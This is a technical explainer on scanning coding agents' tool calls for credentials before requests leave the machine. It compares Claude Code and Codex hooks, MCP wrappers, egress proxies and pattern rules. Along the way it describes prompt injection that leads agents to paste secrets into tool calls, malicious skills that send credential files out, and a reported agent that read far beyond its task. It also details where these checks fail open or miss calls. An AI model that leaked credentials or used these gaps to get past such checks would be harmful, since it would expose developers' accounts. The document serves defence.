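# Scanning coding agents' tool calls for credentials before requests leave

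## How can a coding agent's request carry a credential out?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. Developers run these agents on machines that hold credentials such as API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys, which give whoever holds them access to a service or account. The agents also fetch web pages, run searches and send requests to outside services. Waldrep (2026) identifies this combination of secrets and network access as the problem in *4 Ways Your AI Coding Agent Exfiltrates Secrets*. One response is credential scanning, in which a program checks each request before it leaves and stops or rewrites any that appears to contain a credential.

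### The agent loop

The model inside a coding agent only produces text, so it relies on ordinary software around it, here called the agent software, to open files and contact servers. The agent software sends the model its context, which contains the developer's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the session so far. The model replies with either an answer for the developer or a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments (the values it needs, such as a file path or a search query). The agent software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model, which then writes its next call. Fixing one bug can take dozens of these turns, and a password that enters the context early normally stays there and is sent again on each later turn.

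*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a proposal for stripping personal data from agents' requests, treats writing a tool call's arguments and executing the tool as separate stages, with a trust boundary between them. At that boundary, the call is data that has not yet had any effect. A hook in the agent software can check it there, or a proxy on the network can check it further along.

Some tools come with the agent software. Agents call others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for using tools that separate servers offer. For example, the operator of an issue tracker can publish an MCP server with a tool for filing bug reports, which any agent software that supports MCP can call. The server may run on the developer's own machine or on someone else's. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), a paper on testing such tools, models a tool as a program that takes in environment variables,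 local files and sometimes network content along with the agent's arguments. The tool's output may go into the model's next prompt.

The invented calls below show what outbound requests look like. Placeholders mark the places where a real credential could end up without anyone having planned it. The first is a web fetch:

```json
{"tool": "web_fetch",
 "arguments": {"url": "status.example.com/v1/health?key=EXAMPLE-KEY-123"}}
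```

A web search has a single line of free text as its argument:

```json
{"tool": "web_search",
 "arguments": {"query": "payment error 401 invalid key EXAMPLE-KEY-123"}}
```

An MCP call can hold objects inside other objects. JSON, the format of all these examples, allows such nesting to any depth:

```json
{"tool": "create_issue",
 "arguments": {
   "title": "Deployment fails after update",
   "details": {
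     "log": "connection refused",
     "settings": {"REGION": "eu-west", "DB_PASSWORD": "EXAMPLE-PASSWORD"}}}}
```

A web search can carry a credential out when the model copies an entire error message that contains a key into the query. A bug report can do so when the model attaches the program's settings, with a password nested two levels down. Neither call needs the credential. Fetching a URL is harder to handle because some services require a key in the URL.

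### How credentials get into the context

Programs need credentials to run, so developers leave them where programs can find them. One common place is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to each program it starts. A file named .env lists such values for a single project. Cloud providers' command-line tools keep their keys in configuration files in the user's home directory. *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, a blog post from Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family that searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, including the Amazon cloud credentials file, the folder for SSH keys and the settings file of the JavaScript package manager npm.

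A coding agent that runs with the developer's permissions can read all of these. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the security term "ambient authority" for this arrangement, in which a program inherits every privilege of its host process and nobody has to grant it access to any particular credential.

Ordinary work often puts a key into the model's context, which access alone does not do. When the agent opens a configuration file to look up a port number, the tool usually returns the surrounding lines too, including any passwords. Coding agents tend to read .env files even when the task has nothing to do with configuration, according to Roleke, a developer who sells a gateway product for this problem and so has an interest in it. Command output can also contain credentials. For example, a failed deployment may print its full connection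 string, and the agent needs that output to work out what went wrong.

People also write credentials directly into files meant for the agent. Many projects contain an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent software loads at the start of a session. Radware's *The New .env*, a security vendor's survey of these files in repositories, found Google API keys most often, but also production database connection strings that included the password. In two-thirds of the repositories with such a leak, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. MCP configuration files also often hold the key for the server they describe. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code* reports that GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files.

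Unless the model runs locally, the agent software sends the context to the model's provider on every turn, as Roleke points out, so any credential in the context leaves the machine. A check on tool calls addresses only the next step, in which the model copies something from its context into a request to somebody else.

The best measurement of how credentials reach the context comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied agent skills, the packages of written instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the total, from a snapshot of the large public marketplace SkillsMP taken on 12 February 2026. Keyword matching and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 skills that seemed to handle credentials unsafely. The team then ran each of these under Claude Code in an isolated container, with mock keys in environment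 variables and configuration files. They also passed keys as start-up arguments where a skill's documentation specified them. Every key carried a marker unique to the skill, so the team could trace the origin of any key that surfaced in network traffic, an unexpected file or printed output. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction planted in the material it processed. This left 1,427 suspicious skills, all of which three of the researchers reviewed by hand.

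They confirmed leaks in 520 skills (3.1% of the sample), containing 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked through carelessness. The second group accounted for 1,371 issues, of which they attributed 1,007 (73.5%) to debug logging. Typically, a developer had made the script print a token during testing and never removed the line. In a conventional program, the token would go to a screen or a log file. Agent software captures printed output and places it in the model's context, where it is available for every later tool call.

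The 73.5% is a share of the careless issues only; the same issues make up 59% of all 1,708. The 3.1% is probably low, because the team never ran the 13,866 skills that the earlier filters had dropped, and the code analysis did not follow a credential from one variable to another. Neither number measures how often credentials leave in tool calls. A printed token has reached the model's context, but the study did not count how often a later request sent one out.

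### Accident, prompt injection and tools that ask for too much

Some credentials leave by accident, with no attacker involved, when the model includes more than the tool needs. For example, a model with a log in its context may fill a tool's free-text field with whatever seems relevant to the task. Li and Xu found unnecessary personal data in 81–88% of the calls that three older models made on everyday, non-coding tasks, but that rate is for data such as home addresses and medical appointments and does not apply to API keys.

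There is more direct evidence that credentials appear in arguments. Claude Code can save an approved command to a file so that it doesn't have to ask again, and the saved copy includes any password in the command. *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials from approved commands in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, where people had committed the file along with their code. A shell command is the argument of a tool call, so these were real credentials in arguments. However, many of the commands may never have contacted an outside service, and the count doesn't show how many did.

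Another accidental case dates from November 2026. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file. The assistant then read all the variables on the PC, and over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files. Live production passwords and HR tokens leaked. The account appears to come from the network-security company NordLayer, because the news site TechRadar tagged the article with the names of NordLayer and its product AI Scout. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) had covered the launch of AI Scout, which gives a company a single view of its staff's AI tools, prompts and agents. NordLayer therefore has a commercial reason to publicise such a case. The report also relies on the assistant's own description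 of what it did, which is weaker evidence than a log of its requests. The incident is a believable example of an agent pulling far more into its context than the job required, but it is weak evidence for any claim about tool calls to outside services.

An attacker can cause a leak through prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as instructions. This works because the developer's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as one run of text, and the model can't reliably separate what it should obey from what it should only read. GitHub warns that outsiders can plant such text in README files, issues and comments on pull requests (proposed code changes), and that it can trick an agent into pasting credentials into MCP tool calls. Anyone with an account can open an issue on most public repositories, so an attacker needs no access to the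 developer's machine.

In Chen and colleagues' hostile runs, 237 of the 437 careless skills exposed credentials when they processed a planted instruction but exposed none in at least two of the three ordinary runs. Exposure here includes printed output, so not all of these cases sent data to an attacker. The result also seems to conflict with the study's finding that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak during normal execution, because skills that leak mainly under attack should lower that number.

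A credential can also leave because a tool's description calls for it. The agent software shows the model a description of each tool and its fields, and the model tries to fill them in. Whoever runs the tool writes the description, so a dishonest operator can ask for data the tool doesn't need. To the model, such a request looks much like a legitimate required field. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) documents coding agents that disclosed internal context, most notably their standing instructions, in arguments to a tool of this kind.

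### What a content check has to decide

Companies have long inspected outgoing email and file uploads to stop sensitive content from leaving, a practice called data loss prevention (DLP). Waldrep, who recommends an open-source scanner for the job, applies the same idea to the URLs, headers and bodies of an agent's web requests. Under this approach, MCP calls need their own inspection layer because their arguments go first to the MCP server, which can forward them wherever its operator likes.

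For a coding agent, the check examines a single tool call before it is sent and decides from the contents whether to let it through. The main attraction of checking content is that the check does not need to know why the model wrote the call, so nobody has to solve prompt injection first. A live database password in a bug report to a public tracker should not go out, whether the model was careless or followed an instruction in a planted comment or the tool's own description.

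A content check is most likely to catch accidental leaks, since the model usually copies the credential unchanged and no one is trying to hide it. With prompt injection, an adversary has some control over the form the data takes, so the check may stop a credential in its normal format but is much less reliable against other forms. When a tool asks for too much, the check helps if the request is for an API key, but standing instructions and private source code have no key format to match. GitHub similarly cautions that the scanning in its own MCP server will not stop leaks of non-secret data, model behaviour outside tool calls, or traffic through channels it does not scan.

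A script that the agent runs can also send out a credential. One malicious skill in Chen and colleagues' sample advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker's address. The tool call that starts such a script can contain only the command to run it, so a check that reads only the call's arguments would miss the credential.

Agents also routinely use credentials for legitimate work, so the presence of one is not enough to show that a call is improper. A request to a payment service, for example, has to carry that service's key. Of the 1,427 skills that Chen and colleagues' sandbox flagged, reviewers cleared 907 because the documentation declared the transmission and the skill needed it to function. The reviewers had to read the documentation to tell authorised use from theft, which the sandbox could not do. A check on a live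 call has to make the same judgement without reviewers, using the credential, the tool's name and whatever the call reveals about its destination.

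## Where can the check sit, and which requests does it see?

A check can run at four points between the model and an outside service. The earliest is a hook, a program that the agent software runs just before it executes a tool call. A wrapper around an MCP server can inspect calls to that server. An egress proxy, a server that the machine's outbound network traffic must pass through, can inspect requests as they leave. The service that receives a request can also check it on arrival.

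| Position | What it can read | What it misses | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent software | The tool's name and its arguments, before encryption | Tools that trigger no hook, and requests from scripts that the agent starts | In Claude Code, most failures let the call through by default |
| MCP wrapper | Every call to the server it wraps, and the replies | Built-in tools, other servers, and whatever the server sends on its own | If the wrapper crashes, the agent loses that server's tools |
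| Egress proxy | Traffic from any program on the machine, including scripts | The contents of encrypted requests, unless it decrypts them, and searches that run on the model provider's servers | If the proxy is the only way out, all traffic stops; otherwise programs may connect directly |
| Receiving service | The complete request | Requests to every other service | The sender usually can't tell |

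### A Claude Code hook, step by step

Claude Code's PreToolUse hook event fires after the model writes a tool call and before the tool runs. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a settings file links the event to a handler, which can be as simple as a shell command that starts a scanning script. An optional matcher limits the hook to tools with certain names.

Take the earlier example of a bug report with a database password in its settings, and suppose that the issue tracker's MCP server has the name "tracker". Claude Code starts the script and passes it a JSON object, roughly like this one (invented and shortened):

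```json
{"hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
 "cwd": "/home/dev/shop",
 "tool_name": "mcp__tracker__create_issue",
 "tool_input": {
   "title": "Deployment fails after update",
   "details": {"settings": {"DB_PASSWORD": "EXAMPLE-PASSWORD"}}},
 "mcp_server": {"name": "tracker", "source": "project"}}
```

The `tool_input` field holds the arguments, so the script must search the nested objects for the password. For a web fetch this field would hold the URL, and for a search, the query. The `mcp_server` field, which requires version 2.1.274 or later, gives the server's name and the source of its definition, such as a plugin or the project's configuration. Anthropic advises developers to base trust on the source rather than the name.

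If the script exits with code 0 and prints nothing, the call continues to Claude Code's normal permission rules, which may still ask the developer for approval. To stop the call, the script prints a decision:

```json
{"hookSpecificOutput": {
   "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
   "permissionDecision": "deny",
   "permissionDecisionReason": "details.settings contains a password"}}
```

Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason, so the model can try again without the password. The script can instead return new arguments in `updatedInput`, with a placeholder where the password was, and Claude Code runs the tool with those. The script can also return "ask", which normally makes Claude Code ask the developer to approve the call.

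Rewriting is less reliable in auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls instead of the developer. Claude Code may deny a rewritten call because the classifier checked only the model's original version. The model can then submit the rewritten call itself for review. Anthropic lists exemptions for shell commands and file edits in some sessions, but none for MCP calls or web fetches, which are the calls most likely to need redaction.

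If several hooks match one call, Claude Code runs them in parallel. If any hook denies the call, that decision takes precedence, so another hook's approval can't override a credential scanner's denial.

### Matchers that miss

In Claude Code, the matcher `mcp__tracker__.*` covers every tool on an MCP server named `tracker`. MCP tools have names of the form `mcp__server__tool`, and the final `.*` stands for any tool on the server. The shorter `mcp__tracker` matches nothing, because Claude Code treats text containing only letters and underscores as an exact name, and no tool has that name.

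Tools have longer names when their server comes with a plugin. If a plugin called "helpdesk" supplies the `tracker` server, its `create_issue` tool is named `mcp__plugin_helpdesk_tracker__create_issue`, and a hook for `mcp__tracker__.*` never runs on it. On Windows, Claude Code may send shell commands through a separate PowerShell tool, which a matcher for Bash alone doesn't cover.

In all these cases the hook does not start, and to the developer that looks the same as a hook that ran and found nothing. A credential scanner is therefore safer without a matcher. Claude Code then runs it on nearly every tool call, including calls to servers installed later. The drawback is that an extra program starts each time the agent opens a file or lists a directory.

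### When the hook itself breaks

A check fails open if calls go through when it isn't working, and fails closed if they are blocked. Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open. A script can block a call by printing a denial or exiting with code 2, but a script that crashes usually exits with code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure. Claude Code then shows an error notice and runs the tool anyway. It does the same if the settings file gives the wrong path to the script or if the script prints malformed JSON. The tool also runs if the hook times out. The default limit for most events is 600 seconds, so a stalled scanner can delay a call for ten minutes before it runs unchecked.

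Since version 2.1.295, developers have been able to add `"onFailure": "block"` to a hook so that Claude Code blocks the tool call when the hook fails, instead of letting it proceed. The setting works for hooks that run a command or contact a web address. It isn't available for hooks that use a tool on an MCP server, and the call proceeds if that server isn't connected. To test the setting, Anthropic suggests leaving the hook's script missing and asking Claude to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should refuse.

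Developers can switch off hooks defined in their own settings. A company that wants the check on every machine therefore needs an administrator to install the hook through managed settings, where developers can't switch it off. Cloud sessions don't read the settings file in a developer's home directory, so a hook defined only there won't run in them.

### Codex and the web search gap

OpenAI's Codex has an event with the same name and accepts the same form of denial, but its coverage is narrower. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026 PreToolUse could intercept shell commands, file edits and MCP calls, but not web searches. A month earlier, serpro69's *ADR 0005*, a project's note on its own security hooks, reported the same gap and added that hooks could not intercept Codex's file-reading tool. Version 0.148.0, released in August 2026, changed how hooks run, but neither of the two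 additions that Vaughan (2026) describes in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* extends hooks to web search. Teams that depend on this coverage should run a harmless search to see whether their hook starts.

On that evidence, no hook would run on a Codex search query containing a pasted error message and its API key. The damage depends on where the query goes. OpenAI lets users control web search separately from network access for commands, and by default Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI already receives the whole context as the model's provider, so a key in a default search reaches no new company, but a live search could send it beyond OpenAI.

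OpenAI calls PreToolUse "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. Even for the shell, hooks in May intercepted only simple calls and did not fully cover `unified_exec`, a newer way of running commands.

A hook that works in Claude Code can also fail open in Codex. Suppose a scanner denies clear matches and returns "ask" for doubtful ones. In May, Codex did not support "ask" for this event, so it marked the hook as failed and ran every doubtful call. The August release added hooks that run in the background. These suit logging, but Vaughan warns that Codex ignores any denial they return. Codex also skips a new or changed hook until someone reviews it, so editing a scanner's hook definition turns the check off until that review. OpenAI's May page says that hooks are on by default, but Vaughan says they are off,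 which is a reason to set the option explicitly.

### How coverage differs between assistants

Because every assistant has its own hook system, a team that uses several must maintain a separate version of each hook, as Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, points out. Security companies sell ready-made sets. GitGuardian's command-line scanner, ggshield, installs hooks that inspect prompts, tool calls before they run and tool output afterwards. GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks* gives the support for nine assistants, which differs mainly in the last of these stages:

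| Assistant | Secret in a command or file read, before the tool runs | Secret in the output, after the tool has run |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Mistral Vibe | Blocked | Withheld from the model for every tool |
| Claude Code | Blocked | Withheld if it comes from a shell command or a file; with any other tool, including MCP, the developer only gets a notification |
| Cursor, VS Code, Copilot CLI, Kiro CLI, Kiro IDE | Blocked | Notification only |
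| Junie CLI | Blocked | No check |

The output column matters for outbound requests because tool output is a main way credentials enter the context. If the hook withholds a log that contains a token, the model can't copy that token from the log into its next call. If the hook only sends a notification, the model has already received the token, and GitGuardian advises the developer to replace it.

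The "Blocked" entries throughout the middle column may not apply to web fetches and web searches. GitGuardian says this stage covers file reads, shell commands and MCP calls, but doesn't mention either kind of web request. A scanner also runs only if the assistant starts it. *Bug* (2026), a user's report on Cursor's forum in May, describes a version of Cursor whose hooks did not fire for the built-in web search, although Claude Code's did. No company's hook could have inspected search queries in that version of Cursor.

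Some gaps depend on how the developer starts the assistant. GitGuardian covers Junie on the command line but not inside a JetBrains editor, where Junie runs no hooks. Kiro's command-line version uses the installed hook only in v3 mode, and developers in other sessions get no warning that the hook is inactive. Support also changes quickly. GitGuardian (2026) did not announce coverage of Codex and Mistral Vibe until September.

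Other vendors check at different stages. Sonar's Codex integration checks prompts and tool output, while its Claude Code integration checks prompts and also runs before file reads and writes. Both can keep credentials out of the context, but neither description mentions outgoing MCP calls. Buyers can't tell from "supports Codex" which events and tools a product covers, so they need to ask.

### The check as an outbound channel

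ggshield does not recognise secrets on the developer's machine when it runs as a hook. It sends the content to GitGuardian, whose servers scan it and return the result. GitGuardian's *Data handling & privacy* lists what leaves: the prompt, or the file, shell command or MCP call that the agent is about to use, on every interaction. GitGuardian also keeps a record of each MCP call, including the tool's input, which is exactly where a misplaced credential would be. A company that installs the hooks to stop data going to unapproved services has thus approved one more recipient, and that recipient gets the harmless files as well.

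CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* has a similar design. It sends the content of each hook event to CrowdStrike's service, which decides whether to allow, block or transform it. Remote scanning lets a vendor change its detection rules without updating every laptop, but it also sends the content to another party, which a local script avoids. GitGuardian's separate disk scan shows that local detection is possible. It finds secrets on the machine and sends hashed fingerprints instead of the secrets themselves, along with information about the files, the machine and its users.

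A remote check also stops working when the machine can't reach the vendor. GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* says that ggshield lets the action run by default if it has no valid login or if GitGuardian's servers return an error or answer too slowly. The assistant shows a warning that the action wasn't scanned. If ggshield doesn't recognise the assistant, the warning goes to an error stream that most tools hide. Administrators can change the policy from "allow" to "block".

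That setting and Claude Code's `onFailure` cover different failures. If the ggshield program is missing, it can't apply its own policy, so Claude Code's setting applies. If ggshield starts normally but can't scan, it returns "allow" as a valid answer. GitGuardian's *ggshield secret scan ai-hook* lists the exit code in normal operation as 0, which Claude Code treats as success. A team needs both settings to fail closed in both cases.

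Network restrictions meant to protect the agent can keep a hook from reaching its scanner. GitHub runs its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall that by default allows connections only to GitHub and Copilot addresses, so a hook can't call an outside scanner until an administrator adds a rule. If the hook fails open, every call goes out unscanned until then.

### Requests hidden inside shell commands

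Hooks work best when the argument is the data that will leave, as with a search query or the fields of a bug report. A shell command is a set of instructions, and the hook receives only their text. Consider this ordinary call:

```json
{"tool_name": "Bash",
 "tool_input": {"command": "./deploy.sh staging"}}
```

A script run by the command may read a cloud key from an environment variable, contact three servers and post a message to a chat channel, none of which appears in the command itself. Even when the command makes the request directly, it often contains a variable such as `$DEPLOY_TOKEN`, and the shell inserts the value only after the hook has finished. The malicious weather skill in Chen and colleagues' study also hid its request in a script.

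A hook could open the script and scan it too, but the script may call other programs or build its request from data that doesn't exist yet. The hook could also refuse commands it can't interpret, but that would stop a good deal of normal development work. Cutting off the network for shell commands is simpler where the task allows it. OpenAI says Codex does this by default in its standard sandbox mode. Where commands need the network, the check has to sit further along the request's route.

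### Wrapping an MCP server

MCP gives every call the same format, so a wrapper can inspect calls from any assistant that supports the protocol. The agent software normally starts a local server as a program and exchanges messages with it. To add a wrapper, the developer configures the agent software to start the wrapper instead, which then starts the real server and passes messages in both directions. A remote server needs an MCP proxy at the address where the agent software expects the server.

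The wrapper receives the bug report in this form:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_issue",
            "arguments": {"title": "Deployment fails after update",
                          "details": {"settings": {"DB_PASSWORD": "EXAMPLE-PASSWORD"}}}}}
```

The wrapper can forward the message, replace the password first, or return an error with the same request number, so that the agent gets a reply but the message never reaches the server. The wrapper also handles the tool descriptions that the server sends when the session starts, so it can flag a tool that takes standing instructions or credentials as input before the model starts writing a call to it, whereas a PreToolUse hook runs only after the model has written the call.

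Built-in tools such as the shell and web fetch don't use MCP, so their requests bypass the wrapper. Calls to any server that a developer adds without the wrapper also go unchecked, so the protection depends partly on controlling the configuration file. The wrapper also can't monitor what a server does with an argument after receiving it.

If the wrapper program crashes, the agent can't reach the server and the tool stops working, so the wrapper fails closed without any special setting. If only the scanning step fails, the wrapper keeps running and handles the unscanned message however its programmer chose.

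### Egress proxies and encrypted traffic

An egress proxy handles requests from any program, so it can catch the deployment script's messages as well as the agent's own web fetches, but only if traffic has no other way out. Developers often point programs at a proxy through an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. A firewall rule or an isolated container can prevent this by allowing connections only to the proxy. If the proxy then goes down, all network access stops, including the agent's connection to its model.

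Nearly all web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts everything between the program and the destination. The program asks the proxy for a connection to, say, status.example.com, and the proxy then passes encrypted data back and forth. The proxy can see the hostname and the amount of data, but it can't read the rest of the URL, the headers or the body. In the first invented example, it would miss the key after the question mark.

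The proxy has to decrypt a request to inspect its contents. The company installs its own certificate authority on the machine so that programs there accept certificates the proxy issues. The proxy presents itself to the program as status.example.com, decrypts and scans the request, and sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection. Some programs accept only certificates from their own list and refuse to connect. Administrators then have to configure each one or exempt its traffic, which the proxy then can't scan. The proxy also becomes a sensitive machine, because legitimate passwords pass through it in readable form.

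For web fetches alone, a lighter option is for the agent to send the full URL to a fetching service, which scans it, retrieves the page and returns the text. The service has the URL before encryption, so it needs no certificate on the machine, but it covers only requests that the agent chooses to send through it.

Even with decryption, the proxy can't inspect requests made by tools that run on the model provider's servers. When the provider runs a web search, the developer's machine never contacts a search engine, so the proxy handles only the conversation with the provider. If a scanner blocked every credential in that conversation, it would stop the session as soon as a password entered the context, so administrators have to decide whether to treat the provider as an approved recipient.

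### Checking the hostname before the DNS lookup

Before connecting to a hostname, a computer must look up its numeric address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. The lookup sends the hostname out, and if no server along the way has a stored answer, the hostname reaches the domain's own name server, whose operator can record it. Any sensitive text in the hostname is then exposed to that operator, even if the proxy goes on to refuse the connection.

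The proxy therefore has to scan the complete URL, including the hostname, and compare the destination with any list of permitted sites before it looks up the address. A proxy may do the lookup first because it needs the numeric address to refuse names that lead to machines inside the company's network, but the lookup then sends the hostname out before the scan. After both checks, the proxy can look up the address, test it and connect to that same address.

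The agent's machine also must not look up the hostname before the check. A program configured to use the proxy normally sends it the hostname and lets it do the lookup. If the program isn't configured this way and the network redirects its traffic to the proxy, the program has usually looked up the hostname already. Administrators can block direct DNS queries from the agent's environment or send them through a DNS server that applies the same check. Hooks run before any lookup for the call, as long as the scanning script doesn't look up the hostname itself.

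### Checking at the receiving service

The receiving service already decrypts each request to process it, so it can read every field, whichever assistant or script sent the request. It can also recognise its own credentials more reliably than an outsider can, because it issued them. GitHub checks calls to its own MCP server at the receiving end.

A check at the receiving service runs after the credential has left the developer's machine. An honestly run issue tracker can still refuse a bug report that contains a password, which keeps the password off a public page, but the tracker's systems have already handled it and may have logged it. A dishonest operator has no reason to refuse anything. The developer's company also doesn't control how the check works or whether it is running, and if the service stopped scanning without notice, it would go on accepting requests as before.

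## How does the check find a credential in a URL, a search query or an MCP argument?

Hooks, wrappers and proxies can all run the same kind of scanner. It extracts the text from a tool call, normalises it, tests it for credentials and decides what happens to the call. The earlier bug report makes a good test case if its settings also include a pair of cloud keys:

```json
{"tool": "create_issue",
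 "arguments": {
   "title": "Deployment fails after update",
   "details": {
     "log": "upload rejected: 403",
     "settings": {
       "AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID": "AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE",
       "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY": "wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY",
       "DB_PASSWORD": "EXAMPLE-PASSWORD"}}}}
```

The two AWS values are dummies from AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users*. An AWS access key consists of an ID and a secret, and a program needs both to sign its requests.

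### Extracting text from an MCP call

MCP arguments are nested JSON, so the scanner has to open each object and list in turn. It records every string it finds, along with the path that leads to it:

```
title                                    Deployment fails after update
details.log                              upload rejected: 403
details.settings.AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID       AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
details.settings.AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY   wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY
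details.settings.DB_PASSWORD             EXAMPLE-PASSWORD
```

The path matters because a real password may be an ordinary word that only a field name such as `DB_PASSWORD` marks as a secret. GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* describes a rule that flags a random-looking value only if it belongs to a name containing "secret", "token", "api key", "credential" or "auth", so the same value passes under the name `object_id`.

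Rules that depend on a field name stop working if the extractor keeps only the values. One remedy is to rebuild each name and value as a line of text, such as `DB_PASSWORD = EXAMPLE-PASSWORD`, before running the rules. The scanner should also test the names themselves, since an object that lists tokens with their owners may use the tokens as field names.

Searching the raw message is simpler than parsing it first, but less reliable. JSON allows a program to write any character in a string as an escape sequence, so a hyphen can appear as `\u002d`, and a rule written for the unescaped key won't match. A JSON parser turns these sequences back into ordinary characters. Some strings contain a second JSON document, such as a log entry, which the scanner also has to parse. The scanner has to check numbers as well as strings, or it will miss a numeric PIN.

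Some arguments contain no text to extract. Waldrep's open-source scanner, Pipelock, works as a proxy and as an MCP wrapper. He explains in *What Pipelock Inspects, And What Tool Policy Inspects Instead* that it doesn't read text in images or transcribe audio. If an agent uploads a screenshot of a terminal showing a key, the scanner receives only image data. Waldrep addresses this with a separate rule that stops the agent from taking screenshots of sensitive pages.

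### Splitting a URL into parts

A web fetch usually has one important argument, the URL, but that single string has several parts. Take this variant of the earlier health check:

```
status.example.com/v1/health?key=EXAMPLE%2DKEY%2D123&region=eu-west
```

A URL parser separates the host (`status.example.com`), the path (`/v1/health`) and the query, which here has the parameters `key` and `region`. Percent-encoding writes a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so `%2D` is a hyphen. The scanner should split the URL before decoding the parts, because decoding first would turn an encoded `&` or `/` inside a value into a separator and cut the value in two.

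The scanner has to treat each part of a URL slightly differently. Query parameters have names, which help identify credentials just as JSON field names do. Path segments have no names, but they can still contain secrets, as in many chat webhook URLs. URL libraries usually convert the host to lower case, so rules that expect capital letters have to ignore case there. A URL can also include a username and password before the host, and a parameter can contain a second complete URL that the scanner has to split into its own parts.

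### Searching free text

A search query has little structure. In "payment error 401 invalid key EXAMPLE-KEY-123", every word is in the same field, `query`. The scanner can split the text at spaces and strip quotation marks, but the field name doesn't show which word is the secret.

GitGuardian's generic rule misses a credential if the text never assigns it to a name. Its documentation gives the example of the phrase "my high entropy api_key" followed by a random-looking value. An error message that a model copies into a search can easily have that form.

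Nearby words can partly replace the missing name. ShieldNet 360's *dlp pattern authoring guide* describes a scanner that checks whether chosen "hotwords" occur within a set distance of a match. In the payment query, "key" comes right before the value. But developers often search for phrases such as "invalid API key" without including a key, so a hotword can only support other evidence. A credential with a distinctive format is easy to find in a query, but a password made of ordinary words is very hard to find unless the scanner already has a copy.

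### Normalising the strings

Text copied from a web page, a PDF or a terminal may contain invisible characters or line breaks. A key with a zero-width space in the middle looks normal on screen but doesn't match a rule that expects only letters and digits. The scanner can remove these characters and convert variants, such as full-width letters, to their usual forms.

Pipelock takes several steps of this kind when it searches incoming text for prompt injection, according to a copy of its documentation on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. They include removing zero-width characters and converting look-alike letters.

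The scanner should test the original string as well as the normalised one, because normalising can hide a credential. For example, a rule that looks for capital letters fails if the string has been converted to lower case. Joining lines can also create a false match from two harmless fragments. Decoding formats such as base64 is harder, since a value may have been encoded several times.

### Matching the three credentials

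Four common tests give different results on the bug report:

| Test | AWS key ID | AWS secret | Database password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the prefix AKIA | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Rule for the name `aws_secret_access_key` | Missed | Found, if the scanner kept field names | Missed |
| Entropy above 4.5 bits | Missed (3.68) | Found (4.66) | Missed (3.50) |
| Comparison with known secrets | Found, if on the list | Found, if on the list | Found, if on the list |

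The scanner only has to find one of the three credentials to block the call. Redaction is harder because the scanner lets the rest of the call proceed, so it has to find all three. A scanner with only the AKIA rule would remove the key ID but let the AWS secret and the database password through.

### Pattern rules with fixed prefixes

A pattern rule is a regular expression that describes the format of one kind of credential. An older copy of *Pipelock*'s documentation gives this rule for AWS key IDs:

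```
AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}
```

The check matches the letters AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A random string of capitals and digits begins with those four letters about once in 1.7 million cases (36 to the fourth power), so accidental matches are rare. Prefix rules also run quickly. Each of ShieldNet 360's rules includes a literal prefix for the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which finds many fixed strings in a single pass over the text. The scanner can then run the slower regular expressions only where a prefix occurs.

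An AWS secret access key has no fixed prefix, so the security product grith identifies it by the name it is assigned to. grith's *DLP gate* lists eleven rules for the outbound check, including one for any assignment to `aws_secret_access_key` and prefix rules for GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI, Stripe and Slack credentials. One rule matches a username and password inside a URL, but none covers a plain database password in a field of its own.

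A pattern rule also can't distinguish a live key from a dummy. In grith's worked example, the check blocks a request containing AWS's published example key. Blocking a dummy does little harm there, but it can hinder an agent writing documentation or searching for a tutorial.

Pattern rules also go out of date when a provider changes its format. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a new format for GitHub App installation tokens, which programs use to act on repositories. The old tokens were 40 characters long. The new ones have about 520 and consist of the prefix `ghs_`, an app ID, an underscore and a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed text format with three parts separated by dots. GitHub warned that the following rule may not match them:

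```
ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}
```

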